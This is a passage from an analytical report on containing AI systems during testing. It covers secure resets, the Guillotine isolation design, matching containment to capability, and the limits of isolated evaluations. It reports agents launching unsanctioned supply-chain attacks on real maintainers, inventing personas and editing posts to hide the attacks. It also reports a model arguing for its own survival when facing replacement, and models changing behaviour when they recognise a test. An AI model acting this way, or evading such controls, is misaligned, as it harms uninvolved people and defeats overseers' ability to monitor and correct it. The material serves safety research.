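- Purge makes recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory, but may leave the device usable. The methods include erase commands built into the drive, and cryptographic erase, which deletes the key to encrypted data.
- Destroy makes recovery just as infeasible and leaves the device unable to store anything again.

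Clear can leave data behind on flash drives, which keep spare space that the user can't address. In the draft's example, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of physical capacity but offers the user only 900. Old data may remain in the other 124, which is enough room for 24 copies of a five-gigabyte model. Some older schemes overwrote a drive as many as 39 times, but Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against this because the repeated passes add very little protection.

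For most AI systems below human level, clearing the drive would probably keep the next system from finding any leftover data, since ordinary programs can't see the drive's spare space. A system with superhuman skill in computer security might reach that space by taking over the drive's controller, so its testers should purge the drive instead.

Cryptographic erase is the most convenient way to purge a drive. The drive encrypts everything from its first use, so deleting the key makes the data unreadable within moments. Staff have to trust the manufacturer's encryption and make sure that no copy of the key survives. Cryptographic erase may be the only form of purge available on rented cloud storage, because the customer has no access to the physical disks. A laboratory that wants to be able to inspect or destroy the equipment it uses therefore has to own it.

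Physical destruction can fail too. Shooting a hole through a drive may leave parts of it readable. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn against relying on shredding or pulverising, except for the least sensitive data, because denser and harder storage can make these methods ineffective. Incineration and melting are safer. Demagnetising, another traditional method, doesn't reliably erase flash memory.

All three grades protect confidentiality, which is only part of a secure reset. A computer with a blank disk can still have altered firmware. After erasing the storage, staff still have to check the firmware and reload the software from a clean copy that the tested system could never write to.

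### The Guillotine proposal

Ordinary computers are awkward to inspect or stop safely because the supervising software often shares a processor with the program it supervises. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a machine that separates the two by giving the hypervisor, the layer that controls what a program can reach, its own purpose-built chips.

Some processor cores run only the model, and others run only the supervising software. The supervising cores have their own memory, and no wiring connects it to the model's cores. This separation removes many of the hidden channels that arise when two programs share circuits. A supervising core can halt the model, read or change its memory, and cut the power to its cores. It can also clear the small amounts of data that collect inside a core's circuits, where a model might hide information for its own later use. This would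 make a reset more secure, because erasing disks doesn't remove that data.

The hardware also prevents the model's cores from running new code. Mickens and colleagues intend this to block runaway self-improvement. A test in which the system writes and runs programs would have to run them elsewhere.

The model can't contact a network card, disk or accelerator directly. It leaves a request in a shared area of memory, which a supervising core examines and carries out if it seems reasonable. Before loading a model, a control console verifies that the chips and supervising software are genuine. Staff also inspect the hardware periodically, partly to find any equipment that the model has persuaded a technician to add.

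If a detector reports misbehavior, the machine can move through six levels of isolation:

1. Standard: the model works normally, under supervision.
2. Probation: the console restricts its inputs or outputs, or orders more logging.
3. Severed: the model loses all communication, but its cores keep their power so that staff can examine its memory.
4. Offline: all cores lose power, and a mechanism physically disconnects the network and power cables. Staff can reconnect them.
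5. Decapitation: the mechanism damages the cables, so somebody has to replace them before the model can run again.
6. Immolation: fire, flooding, an electromagnetic pulse or something similar destroys the processors, cables, cooling and other equipment.

The console needs seven administrators. Three can vote to tighten the isolation, but relaxing it takes five. The supervising software can tighten it by itself but can never relax it. The console and the supervising cores also exchange regular signals, and the machine goes offline if either stops receiving the other's signals.

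This voting rule works well for reversible steps. If each administrator has an independent 10% chance of making the wrong choice, the chance that five of them wrongly relax the isolation is about 1 in 5,700, while the chance that three wrongly tighten it is about 1 in 39. An occasional unnecessary power cut is acceptable in return for that protection. But Mickens and colleagues apply the same rule to burning down the data centre, for which 1 in 39 is far too high. A laboratory that installed destructive equipment would need a stricter vote for the two levels that use it. As with gatekeepers, the real odds of a wrong decision would also be higher than these figures.

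The last two levels seem to add little for a small test. Decapitation has some use, since a technician who is tricked can't simply plug the machine back in. Immolation mainly prevents anyone from restarting or stealing what is on the machine, and staff could melt the drives the next day with less danger to people in the building. Drexler's laboratory had to burn its contents at once because a replicator could escape through a broken wall, but an AI system can't escape from a machine with no power or cables.

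Guillotine is a design, and the paper reports no prototype. Several of its parts have existing counterparts. Apple's chips lock executable code in a similar way, researchers have mathematically proved small hypervisors free of certain kinds of error, and equipment that requires several people to approve an action is on sale. The separated AI cores and the machinery for destroying a data centre are still proposals. OpenAI's 35-second stop control exists but is much more modest.

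Mickens and colleagues intended their design for finished models in public use, at or above human level, which they acknowledged did not yet exist. They wanted regulators to require it for dangerous models and to reduce the legal liability of companies that adopted it. A test laboratory could use the cheaper ideas without waiting for new chips. It could supervise the test from a separate machine, cut the connection automatically when that machine stops responding, and give staff a way to disconnect a system while keeping its memory intact.

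### Scrapping a server or resetting it

Server prices vary with the chips and the contract, so the figures in this example are assumptions. Suppose a server with eight accelerators costs $400,000 and lasts four years, or about 35,000 hours. A reset takes it out of use for eight hours, which wastes about $90 of its working life. A technician spends four of those hours on it at $100 an hour, bringing the total cost of the reset to about $500.

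Scrapping the server after each run costs $400,000 plus disposal, about 800 times the $500 it costs to reuse it, and the lab has to wait for a new one. Over 100 runs, scrapping would cost $40 million instead of $50,000.

Destroying the hardware costs about $400,000 more per run than resetting it, so destruction is worthwhile only if it prevents more than that in expected harm. If a reset had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving something harmful behind, the resulting harm would have to exceed $4 billion to justify destruction. Nobody has a good estimate of the chance or the harm, but a prehuman system is unlikely to justify the expense unless it is exceptionally good at attacking computers.

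A cheaper compromise is to destroy only the drives and reset everything else, which would cost about $10,500 a run if the drives cost $10,000 to replace. This would remove the largest store of leftover data, but it wouldn't deal with firmware in the other components. Another is to run the test without drives, by loading the software into memory from a separate machine, and then cut the power.

The best arrangement for most laboratories is probably to keep the server inside for its whole life, reset it between runs and destroy it when it leaves. If the server ran one test a week for four years and could then have been sold for $40,000, the lost resale value would add less than $200 to the cost of each run. Staff could save the riskiest tests for last, when they are about to scrap the machine anyway.

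Destroying the hardware is more affordable for a small system that runs on a $2,000 desktop computer. Destroying the computer after each of ten runs would cost $20,000, which many research groups could afford. Chandramouli and Hibbard similarly note that destroying cheap storage may cost less than erasing it carefully. Laboratories testing small systems can therefore most easily afford to destroy their hardware, though these systems are usually the least likely to require it.

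### When another copy of the model exists

Destroying the test machine usually doesn't destroy the model, because the machine typically loads a copy of weights kept on a storage server. Anyone with access to that server can load the same weights on another computer and run the model again. Destroying the machine removes only what the run left on it. This costs $400,000, and a reset would probably remove the same traces for $500.

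To get rid of the model itself, staff would have to find and delete every copy, including backups and copies sent to outside evaluators. That may be possible for a small project that has kept good records, but it is hopeless if anyone has published the weights or the system has already escaped. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that a capable model could copy itself across the internet before anybody switches it off.

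Destroying the hardware achieves more when the run has changed the system. A program that rewrites its own code, like the one Yudkowsky's counter was meant to stop, may be much more capable after 10,000 improvements than the version in storage. The improved version may exist only on the test machine, in which case destroying or properly wiping that machine deletes it. But if the laboratory has met Babcock and colleagues' requirement for exactly repeatable runs, staff could recreate the improved version from the original program and the recorded inputs, so they would have to restrict access to those as well.

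### Destruction and evidence

An automatic demolition charge could destroy the best evidence of why containment failed. Investigators of the Hugging Face breach relied on surviving transcripts, and Anthropic needed its records and the model's weights to correct its first account of the Mythos 5 incident.

In the United States, preserving this evidence could become a legal duty in some cases. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to keep the ability to restrict or shut down their systems. After a serious incident, the secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do so. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the automatic records of what the system did. Government inspectors would check that it had complied, and fines for defying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day.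 According to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the bill's two sponsors, keeping forensic records would allow people to learn from failures.

The bill conflicts with destroying laboratory hardware less than it may seem to. The duty to preserve records starts when the order arrives, and by then a machine that burned itself within seconds of a breach would have destroyed them. The bill also excludes red-teaming and "other structured testing" from the incidents it covers. It applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and only to operators that offer those systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A small laboratory testing a prehuman system would be exempt on all these grounds.

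The bill's exclusion for testing is odd because its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of whether the bill would cover that breach. In late November the bill was still in committee, and Lieu wanted a vote before the Congress ended in January.

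In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, thought it very unlikely that the government could use such a law to stop an intrusion immediately. He also worried that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. His first point is persuasive because the secretary must consult the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence before ordering a shutdown. It is a weaker objection to requiring companies to be able to stop their own systems, because staff could do that without waiting for the government.

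A laboratory can stop a system and still keep the evidence. If the system is sending data out, staff can cut the network connection and leave the power on. They can then copy the memory and check that the separate recorder has a complete log before wiping or destroying the machine. Guillotine's severed level works this way. Cutting the power first would erase the working memory, which is often the only record of what the system was doing at that moment. That makes sense only if staff can't tell whether they have found every connection, or if the system is controlling equipment that could hurt somebody.

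### Preserving models for their own sake

Some people object to deleting models. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It wants users and researchers to be able to return to old models. Another reason, which it calls the most speculative, is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

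Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company is still uncertain whether its models have any moral status.

These commitments protect a model's weights, not the machine that ran them, so a laboratory can still securely reset a server or even melt it. They also don't cover a model that exists only for testing. Somebody who takes the moral argument seriously might question that exclusion, since a model's possible experiences don't depend on whether it is released. A laboratory could most easily respond by keeping one encrypted copy of the weights offline. Anthropic describes preserving weights as a low-cost step, and a small model would fit on a single disk in a safe.

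Anthropic's remaining argument is about safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, and misbehaved when it had no other way to avoid being replaced. A system that knows the laboratory will destroy it after the test may have more reason to resist. Haggstrom replies in *On model weight preservation* that people who need a policy to avoid provoking an AI should never have built and deployed it. That rule is reasonable for products but less useful in a laboratory, where staff are testing the system partly to find out whether it resists. They can reduce the problem by keeping an archive copy and leaving the disposal plan out of anything the system reads.

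Haggstrom accepts that the possible welfare of models deserves some caution but objects to an unconditional promise to preserve them. He imagines a released model that turns out, months later, to be extremely good at designing biological weapons. He argues that its developer should be able to shut it down quickly, and that keeping the weights afterwards might be reckless because a thief could steal them or an AI system could copy them out. This objection is strongest for a model proven to be severely dangerous. For most systems below human level, the weights are more useful to investigators than to a thief.

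As a compromise, a reader of Haggstrom's essay suggested that researchers keep a dangerous model in a highly secure, air-gapped archive for a limited time and then delete it permanently. This would suit a test laboratory well. Staff could set the deletion date when they open an investigation and require several people to approve any extension.

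## Matching the precautions to the system's capability

A laboratory can't choose its precautions just by asking how far a system is below human level, because the systems of 2026 are far below it at some things and well above it at others. Melting the drives after every test of a chess program would waste money, but it would be reckless to rely on a software filter to contain a system expert at finding software flaws.

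### What "below human level" leaves open

Whether a system counts as prehuman depends on how the assessor combines its many abilities into one judgement. If the term applies to every system that has yet to match people at everything, it covers some very dangerous systems. If a system stops being prehuman once it beats people at anything, even a pocket calculator no longer qualifies. An average avoids both problems, but it hides the system's individual abilities, which a laboratory most needs to know about.

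In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues avoided a single scale of capability by using Nick Bostrom's list of six "cognitive superpowers": amplifying intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economically productive work. Suppose a human expert scores 100 on each. A specialist system scores 160 at hacking and 20 at the other five, while an all-rounder scores 43 at everything. Both average about 43, so a single scale would place them equally far below human level. But the specialist might still break out of a sandbox that would hold the all-rounder indefinitely.

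The combination of a system's abilities also matters. Babcock and colleagues expect a system that is good at both planning and hacking to look for a technical way out, and one that is also good at technology research to find hidden channels that nobody had considered. A system good at social manipulation would target the staff, and other strengths could help it make them a tempting offer or a credible threat. A laboratory therefore needs a profile of the system's abilities rather than a single capability ranking.

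### The simulated network attacks

The best evidence of uneven ability comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests attacks on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the range The Last Ones, in which a system has to take over a company's network in 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. The range is easier than a real company's network because the system starts with access to it and nobody is defending it.

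In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. Its performance was therefore uneven even within hacking.

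A later version of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before, which makes a real improvement more likely. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

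By December those results were out of date. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

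Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was there to respond, and a configuration error let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. The error affected only the simulation because AISI ran the tests without internet access. The result shows that relying on internal network barriers to contain such a system is risky, though not that either model could break into any well-defended organisation.

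AISI also says that AI systems struggle with some tasks that people do quickly. Using a practice form seems to be one of them. An office worker told to practise on a copy of a government form would normally notice if the copy had closed, but in the case from Anthropic's review, a model lost the copy and submitted the real form. One case doesn't show how often models make this mistake, and people sometimes submit the wrong form too. Still, a laboratory that judged its systems by their clerical work could easily underestimate how well they attack networks.

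### Light, medium and heavy containment

Babcock and colleagues sort precautions into three grades.

| Grade | Standard it has to meet | Examples | What the system may learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Simple and convenient enough for researchers who don't expect to reach human level | Firewalls, sandboxes, virtual machines | Staff keep sensitive material out of its data, perhaps with a content filter |
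| Medium | Raises costs, but keeps them within the same order of magnitude | Special hardware; software that imitates the processor one instruction at a time; live outside supervision | It interacts only with a virtual environment that holds few clues about the outside |
| Heavy | Strong theoretical reason to believe that nothing can get round it | A few shuffled yes-or-no answers; computing on data that stays encrypted; a very inaccessible site | All its computation takes place in a virtual world, with a guarantee that it can't infer anything important about the real one |

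These grades depend on how much inconvenience researchers will accept at least as much as on how dangerous the system is. Babcock and colleagues left the question of which grade a given system needs to later work, so a laboratory can't choose its precautions from the table alone.

The burden of a measure also varies with the size of the system. An air gap could count as light containment for a desktop computer and heavy containment for a large developer's data centre.

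Light containment is meant for groups that don't yet have a human-level system, to keep one from escaping before they notice they have built it. It therefore depends on somebody checking for the breakthrough often enough, since a container that holds for a week is of little use if the checks are a month apart.

The guidelines also nest the grades, so a light system uses some of a medium system's layers, and a medium system uses some of a heavy system's. A laboratory could start with the light layers and add others as its AI systems improve, without rebuilding everything.

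### Turchin's safe threshold

Turchin proposes a much simpler rule. He claims that a question-answering system with an IQ of 100 would be "globally safe" even if people ran it a billion times, meaning that it would fail to take over the world even if it tried. He considers a system with an IQ of 1,000 unsafe to run even once, whatever the question.

Even if this is true, a system of average intelligence still needs a container. Turchin says such a system may be "locally unsafe", like a self-driving car that crashes. All the breaches of 2026 were local in this sense, since they harmed particular companies and public bodies.

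The scale is doubtful because an IQ score compares a person with other people, and on the usual scale 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the average, where there is nobody to compare with. Turchin concedes that intelligence can't really be extrapolated in a straight line. He suggests measuring how well a system compresses text, or giving it an Elo rating, which predicts how often a player will win, but either would still reduce the system to one number.

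He gives a better account of danger in the same passage, where he says it depends on a combination of specific advantages (such as coding skill, money or human help), general knowledge of the world and problem-solving ability. Strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A system's position also matters. An autopilot, for example, is dangerous mainly because it controls a real vehicle. A laboratory can do a lot to restrict a system's money, human help and position, even if it knows little about the system's intelligence.

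The billion runs are another weak point in Turchin's claim. If each run had a 1 in 10 billion chance of causing a catastrophe, a billion independent runs would have almost a 10% chance of causing at least one. The claim therefore requires the risk per run to be practically zero. That may be true of a system with average human abilities that works alone and starts fresh each run, because an ordinary person could not take over the world no matter how many times they tried.

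It is much less clear for copies that work together. Elsewhere in the paper, Turchin measures ability in numbers of people, and guesses that a system equal to about 10 people working together could be useful and still controllable, because one boss supervises roughly that many people. He expects a system equal to more than 1,000 people to break most of the defences he describes. If a system of average intelligence counts as one person, 1,000 cooperating copies would be at that limit.

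About 1,200 agents communicated in OpenAI's July tests. Counting each as a person would be crude, because copies of one model share the same blind spots, so adding copies doesn't remove them. But the investigators thought the group achieved things a single agent probably could not have. Turchin expects any containment to fail eventually if millions of AI systems run for many years.

His rule is therefore most plausible when the runs are truly separate. Secure resets and barriers between simultaneous tests help keep them separate, so the rule can't justify omitting these precautions.

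### How developers grade their precautions

OpenAI uses capability thresholds, stated levels of ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. In cybersecurity, its two main levels are High and Critical. Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

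On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out when its precautions apply:

- The strictest isolation applies to all work involving Astra or OpenAI's specialised cyber models, and to any other cyber-related work.
- Monitoring is compulsory when a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. For Astra, it is compulsory whenever the model uses tools.
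- Stronger sandboxes apply to work that runs code written by a model, and to software that a model's output could compromise.

These rules depend on the model, the subject of the work and what the model can do during that work. This is better than a single threshold. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face breach, though OpenAI had rated that model only High. A rule for Critical models alone would not have covered those agents.

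By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that it was the first OpenAI model to do so. At this level, OpenAI requires safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself, during development as well as before release.

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels take their numbering from the biosafety levels, and the company rewrote the policy behind them in 2026. Its recent rules on isolation depend more on the kind of test than on a safety level. That seems sensible, because Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false murder tip, is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a rule that applied only from a high capability level upward would probably not have covered it.

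In an independent assessment of twelve developers' safety policies, Stelling and colleagues found the commitments weak. They scored each policy on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. In the category that includes containment measures, safeguards against misuse and evidence of safety, the median score was 21%. A company that matched the highest-scoring developer on each criterion in that category would have scored 54%.

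These scores measure what companies promised in writing, which may differ from what they do. They also date from 2025, so they don't reflect the changes that followed the breaches. Some of the criticisms still apply to thresholds. Most policies concentrated on dangers the developer had already listed, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and scored close to zero on looking for unknown ones. A policy can therefore miss a dangerous ability because nobody thought to write a threshold for it.

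### Choosing a container before the first test

A laboratory chooses a container to suit a system's abilities, but it discovers many of those abilities only by testing the system, which already requires a container. Turchin quotes the 2016 containment paper on this problem: "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves".

When a system's capability is uncertain, one option is to assume the highest plausible level. OpenAI did this with Astra, tightening its controls as soon as it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. Internal work on the model that did not meet the new standard had to stop. Twenty-five days after announcing its suspicion, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. If it had waited for confirmation, it would have spent those weeks running a Critical model under controls meant for a weaker one.

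It is hard to judge which hidden abilities a system might plausibly have. A laboratory that guarded against every imaginable one would put even a spam filter in heavy containment. Experts also disagree about how much a system can work out from limited information. Babcock and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's speculation that a superintelligence could learn a great deal about the world from very little data. They contrast this with the view of Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, that acquiring knowledge requires a lot of gradual observation. For a system below human level, George's view seems the better guide. A program that has only ever played video games is unlikely to understand network protocols, though a laboratory shouldn't assume the same of a language model trained on the web.

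Another approach is to test the system at intervals during training and strengthen the container as the system improves. This avoids putting an early version under precautions that only the finished system needs. But each result applies only to the version tested. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that some people judged Mythos Preview from benchmarks of an early internal version, which was close to GPT-5.5 at cybersecurity. The version released in April was much stronger.

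A system may become too capable for its containment between tests, so the containment has to suit what the system might be able to do by the next test, with some margin. Yudkowsky's counter for self-improving programs checks after every change. A full evaluation takes too long to run that often, but staff could schedule one after a set amount of training and stop the run early if a quick check showed a sudden improvement.

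OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which would create natural points for such tests. The tests need not be expensive to run. In the Zero Energy tests, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so 12 test runs would cost about $2,000. The larger obstacle is building the range, which took AISI five months, so a small laboratory would need to borrow one.

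A laboratory can also choose a container before the new system exists by extrapolating from earlier models, but AISI's record shows how unreliable extrapolation can be. AISI measures cyber tasks by the time a human expert would need, and tracks the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the earlier rate would multiply the length by about 2.8 and the later one by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

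AISI also wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's specialists have unusually good access to the models, and a small laboratory is unlikely to forecast better. The method would be even less reliable if ability rose suddenly after some critical point, as it might in a system that can improve itself.

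Extrapolation from earlier models is reliable enough to justify raising the level of precaution, but not lowering it. The safest approach is to estimate the new system's capability from earlier models, run the first test in a container one grade stronger than that estimate suggests, and loosen containment only when the results justify it. This loses some time if the system turns out to be weak, but the mistake of underestimating a strong system may be impossible to undo.

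This makes the circularity less serious, because the laboratory can run the first test without knowing the system's exact level. The containment only has to withstand anything the system could plausibly do during that test. An isolated range such as AISI's can measure hacking ability without giving the system a real target.

### Whether strict precautions for weak systems are premature

Turchin considers his complete design "extremely redundant" for systems below human level, though he thinks parts of it might suit home robots or self-driving cars. He estimates that building all of it could take hundreds or even thousands of people several years and cost billions of dollars. New kinds of AI might then make it obsolete, and the money could have paid for other safety work.

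He also worries that an elaborate container would make its owners overconfident, the way helmets can encourage motorcyclists to ride faster. The evidence on helmets is mixed, but the concern is reasonable because OpenAI ran its July tests without the usual safeguards and relied on isolation that failed.

Strict rules can also backfire because, as Babcock and colleagues warn, developers may ignore or disable an alarm that seems to go off for no reason. Staff who spend two years working around alarms on systems that never do anything dangerous may keep doing it when a dangerous system arrives.

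Babcock and colleagues, however, argue that secure software takes time, independent review and repeated correction, so developers who wait until a human-level system seems imminent will be too late. They cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, as a warning against trusting experts who say that a technology is far off.

This is a strong argument for developing containers early. It doesn't by itself show that a laboratory must use the strictest ones on every weak system, but there is a good reason to use at least some of them. Anthropic's supposedly offline tests had an open connection for months, and such a mistake is least likely to do harm if a laboratory finds it while the system inside is weak.

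Weak systems can also cause trouble. A system with web access could send the police a false tip through an online form, which requires no superhuman skill.

The objections apply most strongly to expensive or restrictive measures. Radio shielding, destroying a server after each run and limiting a system to yes-or-no answers are premature for most systems below human level. Offline copies of software and websites, a separate machine for the logs and a reset between runs cost little for a small system. They also make its test results more reliable, so they are worth having even if the system never tries to escape.

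### Precautions by ability

The table below synthesizes the proposals and incidents and is not a published standard. It is organized by ability because a single capability level would hide the differences between abilities.

| What the system can do | Suitable precautions | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Performs a narrow task, with no language ability and no means of running its own code | A sandbox on a disconnected machine; clear the drive afterwards | The precautions are cheap, and the system has few ways to affect anything else |
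| Uses websites or other software tools | Offline copies of whatever it needs; no live forms or accounts | Even a small model can submit a real form |
| Writes and runs code, but makes little progress on a simulated network attack | The precautions above, plus a private network with no route out, protected logs and a reset between runs | Faulty code can do damage without any plan behind it |
| Sometimes completes an attack on an undefended network, as Mythos Preview did | An air gap with the model inside it, automatic shutdown and purged drives | It may find flaws in sandboxes and shared services |
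| Regularly defeats hardened networks, as the Astra models did | The precautions above, plus a sealed room, separate hardware for each test, two people present, and inspection of everything that leaves | Internal network barriers may not hold it |
| Persuades people as well as a human expert can | Graded results or very short answers; different people to talk to it and to approve any release | An air gap doesn't protect the staff |
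| Improves its own code | A limit on the number of improvements, frequent retesting and restricted access to improved versions | An earlier test may no longer describe it |
| Works with many copies of itself | A barrier round the whole group, and tests of the group as well as of one copy | The group may be able to do things that one copy can't |

A system that fits several rows needs the precautions from all of them. A language model that writes good code and argues well needs both the private network and the limits on conversation, even if it fails at simple clerical work. If the system could plausibly have an ability that the laboratory hasn't yet tested, the laboratory should assume the system has it, at least for the first test.

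Some combinations of abilities call for stronger precautions than the separate rows list. For example, a system that is only moderately good at hacking and persuasion might find a flaw that it can't reach and then persuade a technician to reach it. Staff should therefore test such abilities together as well as separately, using volunteers instead of the laboratory's technicians and an isolated range instead of its network.

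## What a test in isolation can and cannot show

A laboratory that bases its decisions on test results has to know whether those results hold outside the container. There is a simple argument that they often don't:

1. A system's behavior depends on what it can reach and on what it believes about its situation.
2. Isolation changes both.
3. Good conduct in isolation is therefore weak evidence of good conduct outside.

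The argument is mostly right, but it applies to some questions much more than others. Its claims about belief are less well supported than its claims about reach.

### What the system can reach

A system with no email account can't send a threatening email, so the lack of one is no evidence of restraint. Models sometimes hold back only because something is in their way. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises, in which a language model imitated the outside world and nothing reached the real internet. Each exercise had a permitted target, and the researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone else, such as a maintainer of public software.

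Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. GPT-5.5 never attacked, but in its written reasoning it mostly cited practical obstacles, as did Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 in the runs where they didn't attack. The other five models mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. A laboratory that recorded only the outcome couldn't tell a model that was unwilling to attack from one that was stopped by practical obstacles.

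### AISI's live-internet runs

AISI built those simulations because of what happened in its live-internet exercise of July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attacked an established cyber range and a new one that AISI wanted to compare with it. The agents worked in virtual machines. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do.

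The 19 unsanctioned actions came from 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs. Most of the 19 were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the total overstates the number of separate failures.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. An agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind.

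If AISI had cut the connection, the agents would have received error messages. Staff might have noticed some odd attempts to reach public websites, but they would not have seen the invented people, the pressure on the maintainer or the cover-up. AISI later reproduced much of this offline, but only after its researchers had learned from the live runs what to simulate. An isolated test is most likely to miss behavior that its designers did not anticipate.

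The live runs revealed all this by exposing people who had not agreed to take part. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. Isolation is meant to keep a test's safety from depending on strangers being careful. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, so the behavior continued until 28 July, when an alarm for unusual network traffic went off. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

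Even with a live connection, the runs differed from ordinary use. The filters were off, and in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, though some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

### What the system believes

Isolation can lead a model to infer that its conduct is being examined, which may make it behave better than usual, or that nothing around it is real, which may make it behave worse. The results of an isolated test can therefore overstate or understate how well the model usually behaves.

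There is some evidence for the first effect. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark in which models control a simulated robot, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. This is only a correlation, and the episodes that look most like tests may also be the ones with the most obvious danger.

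Experiments that directly change a model's belief that it is being tested give mixed results. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal signs of recognizing a test modestly increased some kinds of misbehavior, such as cooperating with harmful instructions, but had limited effects elsewhere. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites two other experiments that edited models' written reasoning. Schoen and colleagues changed how often models acted covertly by adding or removing thoughts about being tested. Knecht and colleagues found that editing the reasoning had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

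GPT-6 Astra may be an example of the second effect. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues say that recognising the simulation may have driven some of the model's attacks. The model sometimes cited flaws in the simulation as a reason to go ahead. Some of the flaws were real, but in one case it declared a 64-character string fake because it counted only 63 characters. It also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. Its claim that nothing was real may therefore have been an excuse.

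Järviniemi and colleagues tested this possibility with Mythos 5. They took a summary of its work from just before the July attack, added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue with simulated tools. With enough of this evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person. It still attacked in every run with all 16 additions. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

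This counts against the first premise, because what Mythos 5 said about its situation had little influence on what it did. But it also means a laboratory can't find out how a system will behave by asking it. Most of the other models in the experiment showed a similar but smaller gap between what they said and what they did.

Some models are confused about their situation even on the live internet. In the July runs, for example, Mythos 5 called the real people it was attacking "personas". If a model already doubts that its surroundings are real, moving it into a sealed room may not change its beliefs much.

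### How often models recognise a test

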